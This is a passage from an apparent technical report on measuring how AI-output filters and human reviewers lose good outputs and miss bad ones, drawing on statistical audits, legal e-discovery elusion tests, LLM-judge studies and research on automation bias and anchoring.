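A team may also want to use the labels that experts produce during selection. Ordinary conformal selection doesn't allow this, because the ranking has to be fixed beforehand. *ACS* (Gui, Jin and colleagues, 2025) allows it by working up from the bottom of the list. It removes the least promising output, which an expert may then label. The team can use that label to improve the ranking of the remaining outputs, whose labels stay hidden. The method stops when the estimated share of bad outputs falls to the target, and selects whatever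 is left. In the paper's tests, the extra labels helped the method select more good outputs while keeping the share of bad ones within the target.

None of these three methods protects against a change in the source of the outputs. Kotte calibrated the threshold on one data set and filtered another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 tests. Adjusting the threshold after each observed result also failed in 14 of 16 tests, whatever the size of the adjustment. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data, so meeting the target would have required discarding at least a third of the outputs.

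A monitor given the true result for every output, including those it had rejected, stayed within the target in all 16 tests. On easier data, it also passed between 65% and 97% of the outputs. Kotte proves that a method given results only for the outputs it passes cannot guarantee staying within the target under every possible change, unless it passes nothing. Such a method can detect a fall in quality only by passing outputs that may already be bad.

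## How can one estimate how many good outputs were thrown away?

A team that reviews only what its filter passes can measure precision but not the TPR. In the running example, reviewers read 230 candidates and find 40 good ones, so precision is 17.4%. The TPR is 40/(40 + *x*), where *x* is the number of good candidates among the 770 discards. Nobody has read the discards, so the TPR could be anywhere from 5% (if all 770 are good) to 100% (if none are). Reading the 230 more carefully doesn't narrow this range. The TPR of Aletheia's verifier is unknown for the same reason.

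### Reading a random sample of the discards

People can estimate the loss directly by labeling a random sample of the discards, as Cho and Lee did for *RARE*. Suppose auditors read 100 of the 770 discards in the running example, and assume for now that they judge each one correctly. They multiply the share of good candidates in the sample by 770 to estimate how many good ones were thrown away.

| Good ones found in 100 | Chance of this result | Estimated loss | Estimated TPR | Loss could be up to | TPR could be as low as |
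|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 | 100% | 23 | 63% |
| 1 | 37% | 8 | 84% | 36 | 53% |
| 2 | 25% | 15 | 72% | 47 | 46% |
| 3 | 10% | 23 | 63% | 58 | 41% |

The filter loses 10 good candidates, but a quarter of the time the auditors find none of them. They could then easily conclude, wrongly, that the filter loses nothing.

The last two columns give limits at 95% confidence. For an audit that finds nothing, the limit comes from a shortcut known as the rule of three. If a share *s* of the discards is good, the chance that *n* random discards include no good ones is (1 − *s*)^*n*. The largest plausible *s* is the one that makes this chance 5%, so

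*n* × ln(1 − *s*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *s*, ln(1 − *s*) is close to −*s*, so *s* ≈ 3/*n*. With 100 discards, the limit is 3% of 770, or about 23 good candidates, so the TPR could be as low as 40/63.

The rule sets the limit slightly too high here because it assumes an unlimited number of discards. The auditors have read 13% of them, and accounting for that lowers the limit to exactly 21. A tighter limit would take much more reading. To show that the filter passes at least 90% of good candidates, the auditors would have to read about 350 of the 770 discards without finding a good one.

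A small audit is much better at detecting a very bad filter. If 77 of the discards were good, the TPR would be only 34%, and auditors who read 30 discards would find at least one good candidate 96% of the time.

### Reading more of the near misses

If the metric gives scores, discards just below the threshold are more likely to be good than those far below it, so auditors can learn more by reading a larger share of these near misses. Suppose 170 of the discards are near misses and include eight of the lost candidates, while the other 600 include two. The auditors read 50 from each group.

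They then have to weight the results. Each near miss they read stands for 3.4 discards (170/50), and each low-scoring discard stands for 12 (600/50). If they find two good outputs among the near misses and none among the low-scoring discards, the estimated loss is 2 × 3.4, or about 7. Without the weights, the estimate would be 2% of 770, or about 15.

This split reduces the typical error of the estimate from about 8 candidates to 6. A simple random audit would have to cover about 150 discards to be as accurate.

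The drawback is that the auditors read fewer of the low-scoring discards. If they find no good candidates among those 50, the group could still contain up to 36 by the rule of three. The most important losses may be there, such as a proof that scored very low because its method was unfamiliar. A team should therefore always audit some of the low-scoring discards.

### The elusion test in legal document review

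Lawyers have long had to check their discards in this way. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. Large companies have millions of files, so they use search terms or a trained model to choose which ones people read. The remaining documents are called the "null set", and an elusion test measures how many of them are relevant. Lawyers call the TPR "recall".

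ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* defines the elusion sample as a random sample of all documents not due for production or human review. This sample is most appealing when relevant documents are rare, because a random sample of the whole collection would then have to be very large to contain enough of them.

In a patent dispute over a fan worn around the neck, Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, according to the decision on FindLaw. That is only 0.08%, but it implies that the null set contained about 490 relevant documents. Because the sample contained only two, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800. By comparison, Deal Genius had handed over 54 documents ten days earlier.

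TPR can therefore be low even when only a small share of the discards are good, if the pile of discards is big enough. A practitioner writing for JD Supra complains that colleagues choose sample sizes by habit, usually for 95% confidence and a margin of two to five percentage points, regardless of their data. A margin of five points requires about 385 documents. If Deal Genius had sampled that many and found no relevant documents, its null set could still have contained about 4,600 of them.

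### What an elusion test misses

A document can also be lost after the filter has passed it, if the person who reads it wrongly marks it as irrelevant. Douglas Forrest, a consultant who advises plaintiffs, makes this the main objection in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. Forrest's hypothetical case has five million documents:

| | Reviewers marked relevant | Reviewers marked irrelevant | Nobody read |
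|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant ones in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column and assumes the reviewers were right about the rest, which gives a recall of 250,000/330,000, or 76%. Sampling all three groups gives a recall of 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

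Real cases show gaps of a similar size. Forrest cites a 2024 comparison on 169,000 documents in which elusion tests put recall at 94%, 91% and 89%, while fuller sampling put it at 65%, 55% and 69%. In a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, the elusion test sample contained no relevant documents, which implied 100% recall. A blinded expert reviewed a random sample of the whole collection and estimated recall at 64%. The expert's estimate was lower because contract reviewers had rejected many relevant documents. Forrest's clients benefit from stricter checks, but that does not affect the arithmetic.

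The same thing can happen with AI outputs. Suppose reviewers in the running example accept 95% of the good candidates they read and 10% of the bad ones. They accept 38 good candidates and 19 bad ones, 57 in all. If a separate audit correctly estimates that the filter discarded 10 good ones, the filter's TPR appears to be 57/67, or 85%, when it is actually 80%. The filter and reviewers together accept only 38 of the 50 good candidates, or 76%.

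The estimate gets much worse if the auditors make the same mistakes as the reviewers. If they accepted 10% of the bad discards, they would wrongly count 76 bad outputs as lost good ones, and the estimated TPR would fall to about 40%. The real effect could be smaller, because bad discards may be easier to recognise than bad candidates that passed the filter. Correcting the error would take little work, since an audit of 100 discards would produce only about 11 apparently good outputs for a second expert to check.

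Auditors may also make the opposite mistake. Forrest warns that they may be biased if they know that every candidate they see has already been rejected. To remove that cue, one can mix in some candidates that passed and hide the filter's decisions.

Courts have increasingly accepted the case for sampling every group. The usual model is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois's search order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Forrest's example copies its three groups and sample sizes. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports that a New Jersey judge required the same approach from Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription drug benefits. Express Scripts had wanted to leave out documents that had gone through quality control. The judge accepted its target of at least 70% recall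 but did not make it binding. Lawyers still argue about the method. In July 2026, the two sides in a case involving the company Zelis listed it among their unresolved disputes in a *Joint Status Report* (2026).

Pipelines with several filters need an audit of what each filter discards. Forrest points out that if search terms find 50% of the relevant documents and a model then finds 70% of those, only 35% survive both stages. An audit of only the model's discards would miss the larger loss, which is the 50% that the search terms excluded.

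### Many judge verdicts and a few human labels

Human labels cost much more than judge verdicts, so one option is to combine a few labels with many verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained maximum likelihood estimation. Bad outputs are the positives in that paper, so its false positive rate is the FNR here. In this report's terms, the method estimates the share of good outputs *g*, the judge's TPR *t* and its FPR *f*.

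Each output with a human label falls into one of four groups:

| | Judge passes it | Judge discards it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | *gt* | *g*(1 − *t*) |
| Bad | (1 − *g*)*f* | (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*) |

For outputs without a human label, only the judge's decision is known. The judge passes an output with probability *gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*. The method finds the values of *g*, *t* and *f* that make all the observed counts most probable. The estimated number of good outputs lost is *g*(1 − *t*) times the number of outputs.

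The method's new feature is that it restricts *t* and *f* to ranges calculated from the human labels, because an ordinary fit can give implausible error rates when there are few human labels. For example, if the judge passed 11 of 12 good outputs, *t* must be between about 75% and 95%. If it passed 110 of 120, the range narrows to about 88% to 94%. The restriction makes the estimates steadier but can bias them slightly if the true rate is outside the range.

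The method assumes that the human labels are correct, that both sets of outputs are random samples from the same model, and that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on both sets. A team that has labelled only the outputs its filter passed cannot use the method, because it has no counts for the right-hand column of the table.

In one experiment, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues estimated how often an older model, Alpaca-7B, gave unsafe answers. The constraint reduced the average squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A second version divides the outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence, with more human labels taken from the groups where the judge seems less certain. It fits each group separately, then weights the results to represent the whole pool. This version reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce, and by up to 23% in a test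 on toxic comments. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of human labels, so a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more.

Those gains apply to estimates of the share of bad outputs. The extra verdicts help less in estimating the judge's own error rates, which determine how many good outputs it loses. In a simulation with 10,000 judge verdicts, half of the outputs were good and the judge discarded 10% of the good ones. The estimate of that 10% was typically off by about 7 percentage points with 25 human labels and by 3.7 with 100. The 100 labels alone would have given an error of about 4.2 points, so the 10,000 verdicts added little.

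The method is also inaccurate when good outputs are rare. In another simulation, only 1% of the outputs were good and the judge was right 99% of the time. Even with 100 human labels, the estimated share of good outputs was typically off by about six percentage points, several times the true share. A sample of 100 usually contains one good output or none.

For a pool like the running example, the result depends mostly on having an accurate FPR. The filter passes 23% of all candidates, which fits a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 20% and a base rate of 5%. If the team thought the FPR was 21%, it would estimate a base rate of 3.4%. Overestimating the TPR by one point would change the estimate only to 4.9%. When 95% of the outputs are bad, an error in the FPR matters about 19 times as much as an equal error in the TPR.

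The method therefore works best for pools with many good and many bad outputs. When good outputs are rare and reviewers have already read everything that passed, it is probably better for them to label discarded outputs directly.

### Why agreement between judges is not accuracy

Some teams have no expert labels. DeShong and colleagues had none in October 2026 when they tried to narrow down the choice of LLM judges for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. Two small models, each trained on three different amounts of data, answered 200 scenarios, producing 1,200 responses. Five LLM judges scored every response on seven qualities, including correctness, safety and whether it contained invented claims.

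The screening compared three judges that a college could run on its own computers with two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A local judge passed for a quality if its ranking of the responses matched the commercial judges' rankings about as well as the two commercial judges' rankings matched each other. Two of the three local judges passed for six of the seven qualities.

That standard was not very demanding. The commercial judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.58 with each other for correctness and only 0.34 for safety. A local judge also passed if the data were too sparse to show a difference, which DeShong and colleagues stress is not evidence of equivalence.

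Agreement between judges cannot settle whether a response contains invented claims. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of the 400 responses from the two fully trained models for invented claims, and no other judge flagged 39 of these. If those 39 flags are wrong, a filter based on GPT-6.1 Sol would wrongly discard 39 responses. If they are right, the other four judges would all pass responses with invented claims. A majority vote would pass these responses in either case, but the number of judges on each side is not evidence about what the responses contain. DeShong and colleagues leave these cases for experts to resolve.

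Agreement can be high because judges rarely give low scores. The commercial judges gave the same relevance score to 92% of responses, but most of those scores were perfect, and the correlation between their rankings was only 0.56. Two judges that passed everything would agree 100% of the time and be useless as filters. Judges can also agree because they make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine sometimes did.

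Tests with known answers are more informative, even without an expert. In the dental study, 35 responses ran on until they hit the length limit, and nearly all of them ended in repeated, unrelated or fabricated text. One local judge rated their relevance almost as highly as that of normal responses, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete. A non-expert can see that these ratings are wrong. But such tests mostly expose bad outputs that a judge would pass, so finding lost good outputs still requires someone who can recognise them.

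DeShong and colleagues have proposed, but not yet carried out, a final stage in which experts grade a sample without seeing the judges' scores. They would accept a judge if it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

The experts must also answer the same question as the judge. In the study by Selvam and Ghosh, the labels covered only the planted error. This mismatch mattered most for answers that refused the question or pointed out conflicting evidence, which drew 176 of the 209 flags that looked like false alarms.

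### When to audit again

An audit measures one filter on one source of outputs. If the team replaces the model that generates the candidates, it needs a new audit, since Iyengar's tests showed how much a filter's error rates can change with the generator. A new kind of task can also change them. DeShong and colleagues warn that a choice of judge can become outdated within months.

When only the filter changes, a new estimate takes less work because the human labels on existing outputs still apply. The team can run the new filter on those labelled outputs and use the original sampling weights to estimate how many good ones it would discard. If the only change is a stricter threshold, the auditors have already sampled the old discards and need to sample only the outputs that score between the old and new thresholds.

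Labels go out of date if the definition of "good" changes. According to Forrest, earlier decisions may no longer hold when reviewers get new instructions, when reviewers are replaced, or when very different documents arrive. In each case, relabelling a few old items would show whether the standard has changed.

Reading a few discards every week can reveal changes that nobody announced. If auditors read ten a week and found no good ones in 30 weeks, they could put the share of good discards below about 1%, provided nothing had changed in that time. If the share then suddenly rose to 10%, they would have a 65% chance of finding a good discard in the first week and 96% within three weeks.

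## How many of the remaining errors do human reviewers catch?

The running example has so far assumed a reviewer who misses 10% of bad candidates and accepts 95% of good ones. Few of the reviewers researchers have tested do that well. In most studies, people missed between a fifth and two thirds of the errors.

### Measured detection rates

Some doctors now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed such drafts, some with planted errors. On average, they missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Fox and colleagues, who cite the study as a comparison for their LLM judges, report that physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, whether omissions or false statements.

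Fox and colleagues also cite higher figures from other medical tasks. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists looked for words missing from reports and caught 61.8% on average, ranging from 42% to 92%. A missing word is easier to notice than a missing fact because it often makes the sentence ungrammatical.

Natural errors are harder to study because nobody knows in advance where they are. In a five-country study, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians caught only about a quarter of the faulty notes, but many of its flags may have been false alarms. In another study, ten clinicians agreed only weakly about which of an automated judge's flags were genuine.

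The largest experiment used a simpler task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI", and marked it as correct or incorrect. Beck and colleagues had in fact written the figures by hand, and had modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models made in earlier work.

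Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, tested a human checkpoint on real model output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote ten fictional résumés to suit job advertisements, producing 60 rewrites. Takano then corrected each rewrite against a list of the candidate's actual claims, and a model from another company counted the fabrications before and after. The average per résumé fell 59%, from 6.88 to 2.82.

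| Task | Kind of error | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions figures | Misspelt number | 82% |
| | Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| | Number that breaks a rule about what counts | 31% |
| Résumés | Invented name or other identity detail | 100% |
| | Skill or credential from a list of things the candidate lacked | 70% |
| | Exaggerated or altered claim | 64% |
| | Missing qualifier, such as "basic" | 55% |
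| | Other invented claim | 55% |

In both studies, reviewers caught most of the blatant errors but far fewer of those that required close reading or an understanding of the rules. Takano worked under favourable conditions, with a fixed order of checks, a list of likely fabrications and sessions of at most two and a half hours. But the study's author was its only reviewer, so the rates may not hold for other reviewers.

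The miss rate also depends on whether one counts errors or outputs. Takano missed 41% of the fabrications, but 44 of the 58 résumés with fabrications (76%) still had at least one after the review. The difference matters less when a reviewer only has to accept or reject. Suppose an output has seven errors and the reviewer has a 59% chance of spotting each one independently. The reviewer will almost certainly notice at least one, which is enough to reject the output, but has only about a 2.5% chance of finding all seven. If the output has a single error, the chance of rejecting it falls to 59%. A filter probably removes outputs with many errors more easily than outputs with one, leaving the reviewer with the harder cases.

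Reviewers differ a great deal. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts saw suggested labels for medical text from software that predates today's language models. They accepted a median of about 20% of the wrong labels, but one expert accepted 8% and another 58%. In the running example, 190 bad candidates pass the filter. A reviewer who accepted 8% of them would let through about 15, and one who accepted 58% would let through about 110.

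Reviewers also reject good work. One of the emissions figures in Beck and colleagues' experiment was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

Human review can still be very effective. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human reviewers cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, whereas a language model's mistakes usually read smoothly, which may explain part of the difference.

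### Trust in automated output

People tend to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, attribute this tendency, called automation bias, partly to a preference for mental shortcuts and partly to a belief that the machine's judgment is better than one's own.

Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3%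 to 45.5%.

People can make more errors with wrong AI advice than with no advice. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images made up of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice about images that were 60% dark. Participants who saw the advice misclassified 32% to 35% of these images, compared with 4% for participants who worked alone. But the advice helped with images that were 40% dark. Participants who saw it misclassified 3% to 5% of those, compared with 13% for participants who worked alone.

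A filter's "pass" verdict is the same kind of advice, so reviewers who know that a candidate has passed will probably accept more of the good candidates and miss more of the bad ones.

People also differ in how much they trust machines. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public. Everyone identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may be the reason, but their comparison cannot establish this.

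None of these experiments used actual language-model output, and only Beck and colleagues imitated its errors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluent, confident text plausibly makes the bias stronger, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

### The effort of correcting an error

Accepting an output usually takes one click, while rejecting it may mean explaining or fixing the error. Beck and colleagues tested whether this extra work affects reviewers' decisions by asking half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These participants rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones than the others did.

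Bengio and colleagues cite this result as evidence of automation bias, but they don't mention that the extra work also made people less likely to reject correct figures, or that these participants' overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the other group).

The mix of candidates determines whether that exchange is harmless. Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on four wrong figures and three correct ones. In the running example, the reviewer reads 190 bad candidates and 40 good ones. If the share of bad candidates missed rises by one percentage point, 1.9 more bad candidates get through, while a one-point fall in the share of good candidates wrongly rejected saves only 0.4 good ones.

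### Reviewing too much

Heavy workloads can lower the quality of review even if reviewers don't trust the AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

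| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Twenty-four developers with heavy review loads described the same pressure in interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). The paper warns of fatigue and of shallow or skipped reviews.

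Skipped reviews raise the miss rate even if reviewers stay just as careful. If each human review caught 90% of faulty changes, reducing human review coverage from 89% to 68% would raise the share of faulty changes that no human catches from 20% to 39%. The automated reviews would catch some of the changes that humans miss.

He and colleagues did not measure missed errors directly. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Both findings are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not count faults that nobody has noticed yet.

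There is little sign that reviewers treat AI-written code more carelessly than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that the review rate in open-source AI projects was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it came mostly from a few prolific contributors.

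### Errors that are rare

Reviewers also become less watchful when nearly everything they see is correct. In an experiment from *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters in images while a mock AI system drew boxes around the letters it had supposedly found. As the system's accuracy rose, participants more often accepted a box around the wrong letter, apparently because they had stopped checking what was inside. Kahn and colleagues quote a review of earlier research which found that people make more such errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

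The effect seems to appear only after more than a few examples. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, and this made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the remaining seven. Neither experiment used real language-model output.

Errors are not rare in the running example, where 83% of the candidates that reach the reviewer are bad. Rare errors are more likely to be a problem with a filter that works well on good material. For example, about one in 11 of the Django patches that Claude Opus 5.5 would approve at high effort was wrong, so a reviewer might approve ten sound patches before seeing a faulty one.

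Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* tested readers and models on sets in which errors were more common than in normal work. Among 800 consecutive real reports, the error rate was 14.6%.

### Errors that have already fooled a metric

The bad candidates that pass a filter have features that gave them passing scores, and some of those features may also persuade a human reviewer.

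*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test, in which 36 people worked on Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's solutions were correct, some failed an automatic check, and some had a silent defect that the check missed. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the silent defects and were highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others saw the evidence and misread it.

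A visible failure may also prompt people to check later outputs more carefully. Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that an AI's citation of a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. If that reaction is common, a filter that removes the obvious errors also removes some useful warnings. But the interviews rely on people's memories and don't show whether the extra care lasts.

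The experiment doesn't prove that silent defects are harder to recognise, because visible failures also came with an alarm. A cleaner test would hide the filter's verdicts and compare how often reviewers miss errors the filter passed with how often they miss errors it rejected.

Beck and colleagues' results show how large the effect could be. If their four kinds of error (misspelling, wrong year, wrong category and broken rule) were equally common, participants would miss about 33% of them. If a filter removed every error except the broken rules, participants would miss 69% of the remaining errors, even though they would be just as careful as before.

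### The running example after review

The filter passes 40 good candidates and 190 bad ones. If a reviewer accepts 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, they accept 38 good and 19 bad, so a third of the 57 accepted outputs are bad. Without the filter, the same reviewer would read all 1,000 candidates and accept about 143, of which 95 (two thirds) would be bad.

The number of bad outputs accepted for each good one is

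((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (FPR/TPR) × (*m*/*a*),

where *p* is the base rate, *m* is the reviewer miss rate and *a* is the share of good candidates that the reviewer accepts. Without a filter, the middle factor is 1. With this filter it is 20%/80%, or a quarter, so the ratio falls from two bad outputs per good one to one bad output for every two good ones.

That gain assumes that the reviewer still misses only 10% of the bad candidates that pass the filter. A miss rate four times as high, at 40%, would exactly cancel the filter's fourfold improvement. The reviewer would then accept 76 bad outputs and 38 good ones, the same two-to-one ratio as without the filter. Any filter stops improving the accepted mix when the miss rate among the bad candidates that pass it reaches the unfiltered miss rate multiplied by TPR/FPR.

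The reviewer's miss rate can rise from 10% to 40% without extreme assumptions. Suppose 190 of the 950 bad candidates are plausible and the other 760 are obviously wrong, and the reviewer misses half of the plausible ones and none of the obvious ones. Without the filter, the reviewer misses 95 of the 950, or 10%. The filter passes 80% of the plausible ones (152) and 5% of the obvious ones (38), which gives the usual FPR of 20%. Of the 190 that pass, the reviewer misses half of the 152 plausible ones, which is 76, or 40%.

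Gorbett and colleagues' formula for two judges that share mistakes covers the cases in between. With these rates, the share of surviving bad candidates that the reviewer misses is 10% plus 60 percentage points times the correlation between the filter's and the reviewer's mistakes on bad candidates.

| Correlation | Miss rate among survivors | Bad outputs accepted | Bad share of accepted outputs |
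|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 19 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 48 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 76 | 67% |
| 0.67 | 50% | 95 | 71% |

The last row is the worst case, in which the filter passes every error that the reviewer would miss. None of the experiments above measures how strongly the filter's misses correlate with the reviewer's. Kohli's nine LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.39 with one another, and the same correlation between a filter and a reviewer would give a miss rate of about 33%. The correlation between a model and a human reviewer is probably lower, but it could still be above zero.

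This comparison probably understates the filter's benefit, because someone who had to read 1,000 candidates instead of 230 would get tired and miss more than 10% of the errors. To cancel the gain, the miss rate among survivors would have to be four times the unfiltered miss rate, or 80% if the unfiltered rate were 20%. If the unfiltered rate were above 25%, as in several of the studies, no miss rate among survivors could cancel the gain, because it would have to exceed 100%.

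The filter also saves reading time, even when it doesn't improve the ratio of good to bad outputs accepted. Without the filter, a reviewer with time for only 230 candidates could read a random selection containing about 11.5 good ones. At the original rates, the reviewer would accept about 11 good outputs and 22 bad ones. With the filter and a miss rate of 40%, the same amount of reading yields 38 good outputs and 76 bad ones. This is better if someone will check the accepted outputs again, but worse if the harm from each bad output is more than half the benefit of a good one.

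## Which ways of organising review help people find those errors?

The reviewer in the running example accepts 19 bad outputs, or up to 95 if they tend to miss the same errors as the filter. A team can lower that number by making reviewers more careful or by making their mistakes less like the filter's. Very few experiments have tested this with an actual filter, so most of the evidence comes from people checking labels, facts or ratings that an AI supplied.

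### Hiding the score until the reviewer has judged

People who see a number before forming an opinion tend to stay close to that number, which psychologists call anchoring. A reviewer who sees that a proof scored 0.9 may dismiss a doubt about it without checking the proof. Hiding the score should make the reviewer's mistakes more independent of the filter's.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, compared people who saw GPT-4's suggestions with people who didn't. They had 410 online workers label quotes from community conversations with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. In the main test, five people labelled each of 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. The overlap between these majority labels and GPT-4's was 40% when the workers had not seen the suggestions and 81% to 87% when they had, whether or not the screen said that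 the suggestions came from an AI.

The labels were a matter of interpretation, so some workers may have been right to accept a suggestion. But workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions (66 to 79 seconds per quote) than without them (54 seconds). Part of the difference came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used a task with right answers. Ten separate groups of about 72 people judged whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. One group worked without the AI fact-checker, and the others each saw a different selection from its output. The table covers 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about, of which it judged 60% correctly.

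| What people saw | Their accuracy when the AI was right | Their accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | clearly below 61.5% |

Accuracy improved overall only when people saw the evidence without a verdict. Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong, despite several warnings that it could be wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people. A verdict alone seemed slightly harmful, but that could be chance, so the case for hiding a plain "pass" is weaker than the case for hiding a score or an explanation.

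Hiding the filter's score from reviewers takes almost no effort, but they still know that every candidate they see has passed the filter. Mixing in some discarded candidates removes that cue, and the reviewers' readings of them can also count toward a random audit of the discards.

The score may also be useful, so a team can reveal it once the reviewer has recorded a verdict. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, tried this order with 12 experts, who rated teaching videos on a five-point scale before seeing an AI judge's scores. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the scores. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because no group rated the videos twice without the AI.

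Dong and colleagues also replaced some of the judge's scores with false ones. The experts changed only 21% of their initial ratings in those cases, and about a sixth of those changes moved toward the false score. The study had no group that saw the scores before rating, so it can't show how much rating first helped.

### Why agreement with a visible score proves little

Anchoring also affects the labels that teams use to test their filters. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to measure whether models treat countries differently in otherwise identical legal scenarios. The judge compared two answers and scored five kinds of bias from 0 to 3. In an early round, 20 annotators saw the judge's scores and marked each one "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". They agreed with 80.6% of 1,000 scores.

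That figure does not show that the judge is right four times out of five, because annotators may accept scores they would not have chosen themselves. If annotators working alone would have chosen the judge's score 60% of the time, and they accept half of the remaining scores, they would agree with the judge 80% of the time. A better judge with more critical annotators could produce the same rate.

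The effect on a filter's measured accuracy can be large. Suppose someone who can see the filter's verdicts labels all 1,000 candidates in the running example, copying the verdict half the time and judging correctly the other half. They would label as good the 40 good candidates that the filter passed, 95 of the 190 bad ones it passed and five of the ten good ones it discarded. The filter's TPR would appear to be 135/140, or 96%, when it is 80%, and its precision would appear to be 59% when it is 17.4%.

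Abboud and colleagues call the agreement inflated. They used those labels only to adjust their judge's instructions and choose a second judge. To validate the judge, they had two other annotators score 50 pairs of answers without seeing any AI scores. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.74 between the final judge and the early labels, 0.50 between the final judge and the blind labels, and 0.75 between the two blind annotators.

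Anchoring does not explain that whole drop, because half of the blind pairs were the ones on which two AI judges disagreed most, which made them unusually hard. On the other half, chosen at random, the judge scored 0.69 and the annotators 0.81. With only 25 pairs, the judge's true figure could plausibly be as low as 0.34. The judge may be fairly good, but only the blind labels are evidence of that.

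Schroeder and colleagues measured the inflation more directly. GPT-4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 when they compared its labels with those of people working alone. The score was 0.79 when they compared the same GPT-4 labels with those of people who had seen its suggestions.

### Planting known errors

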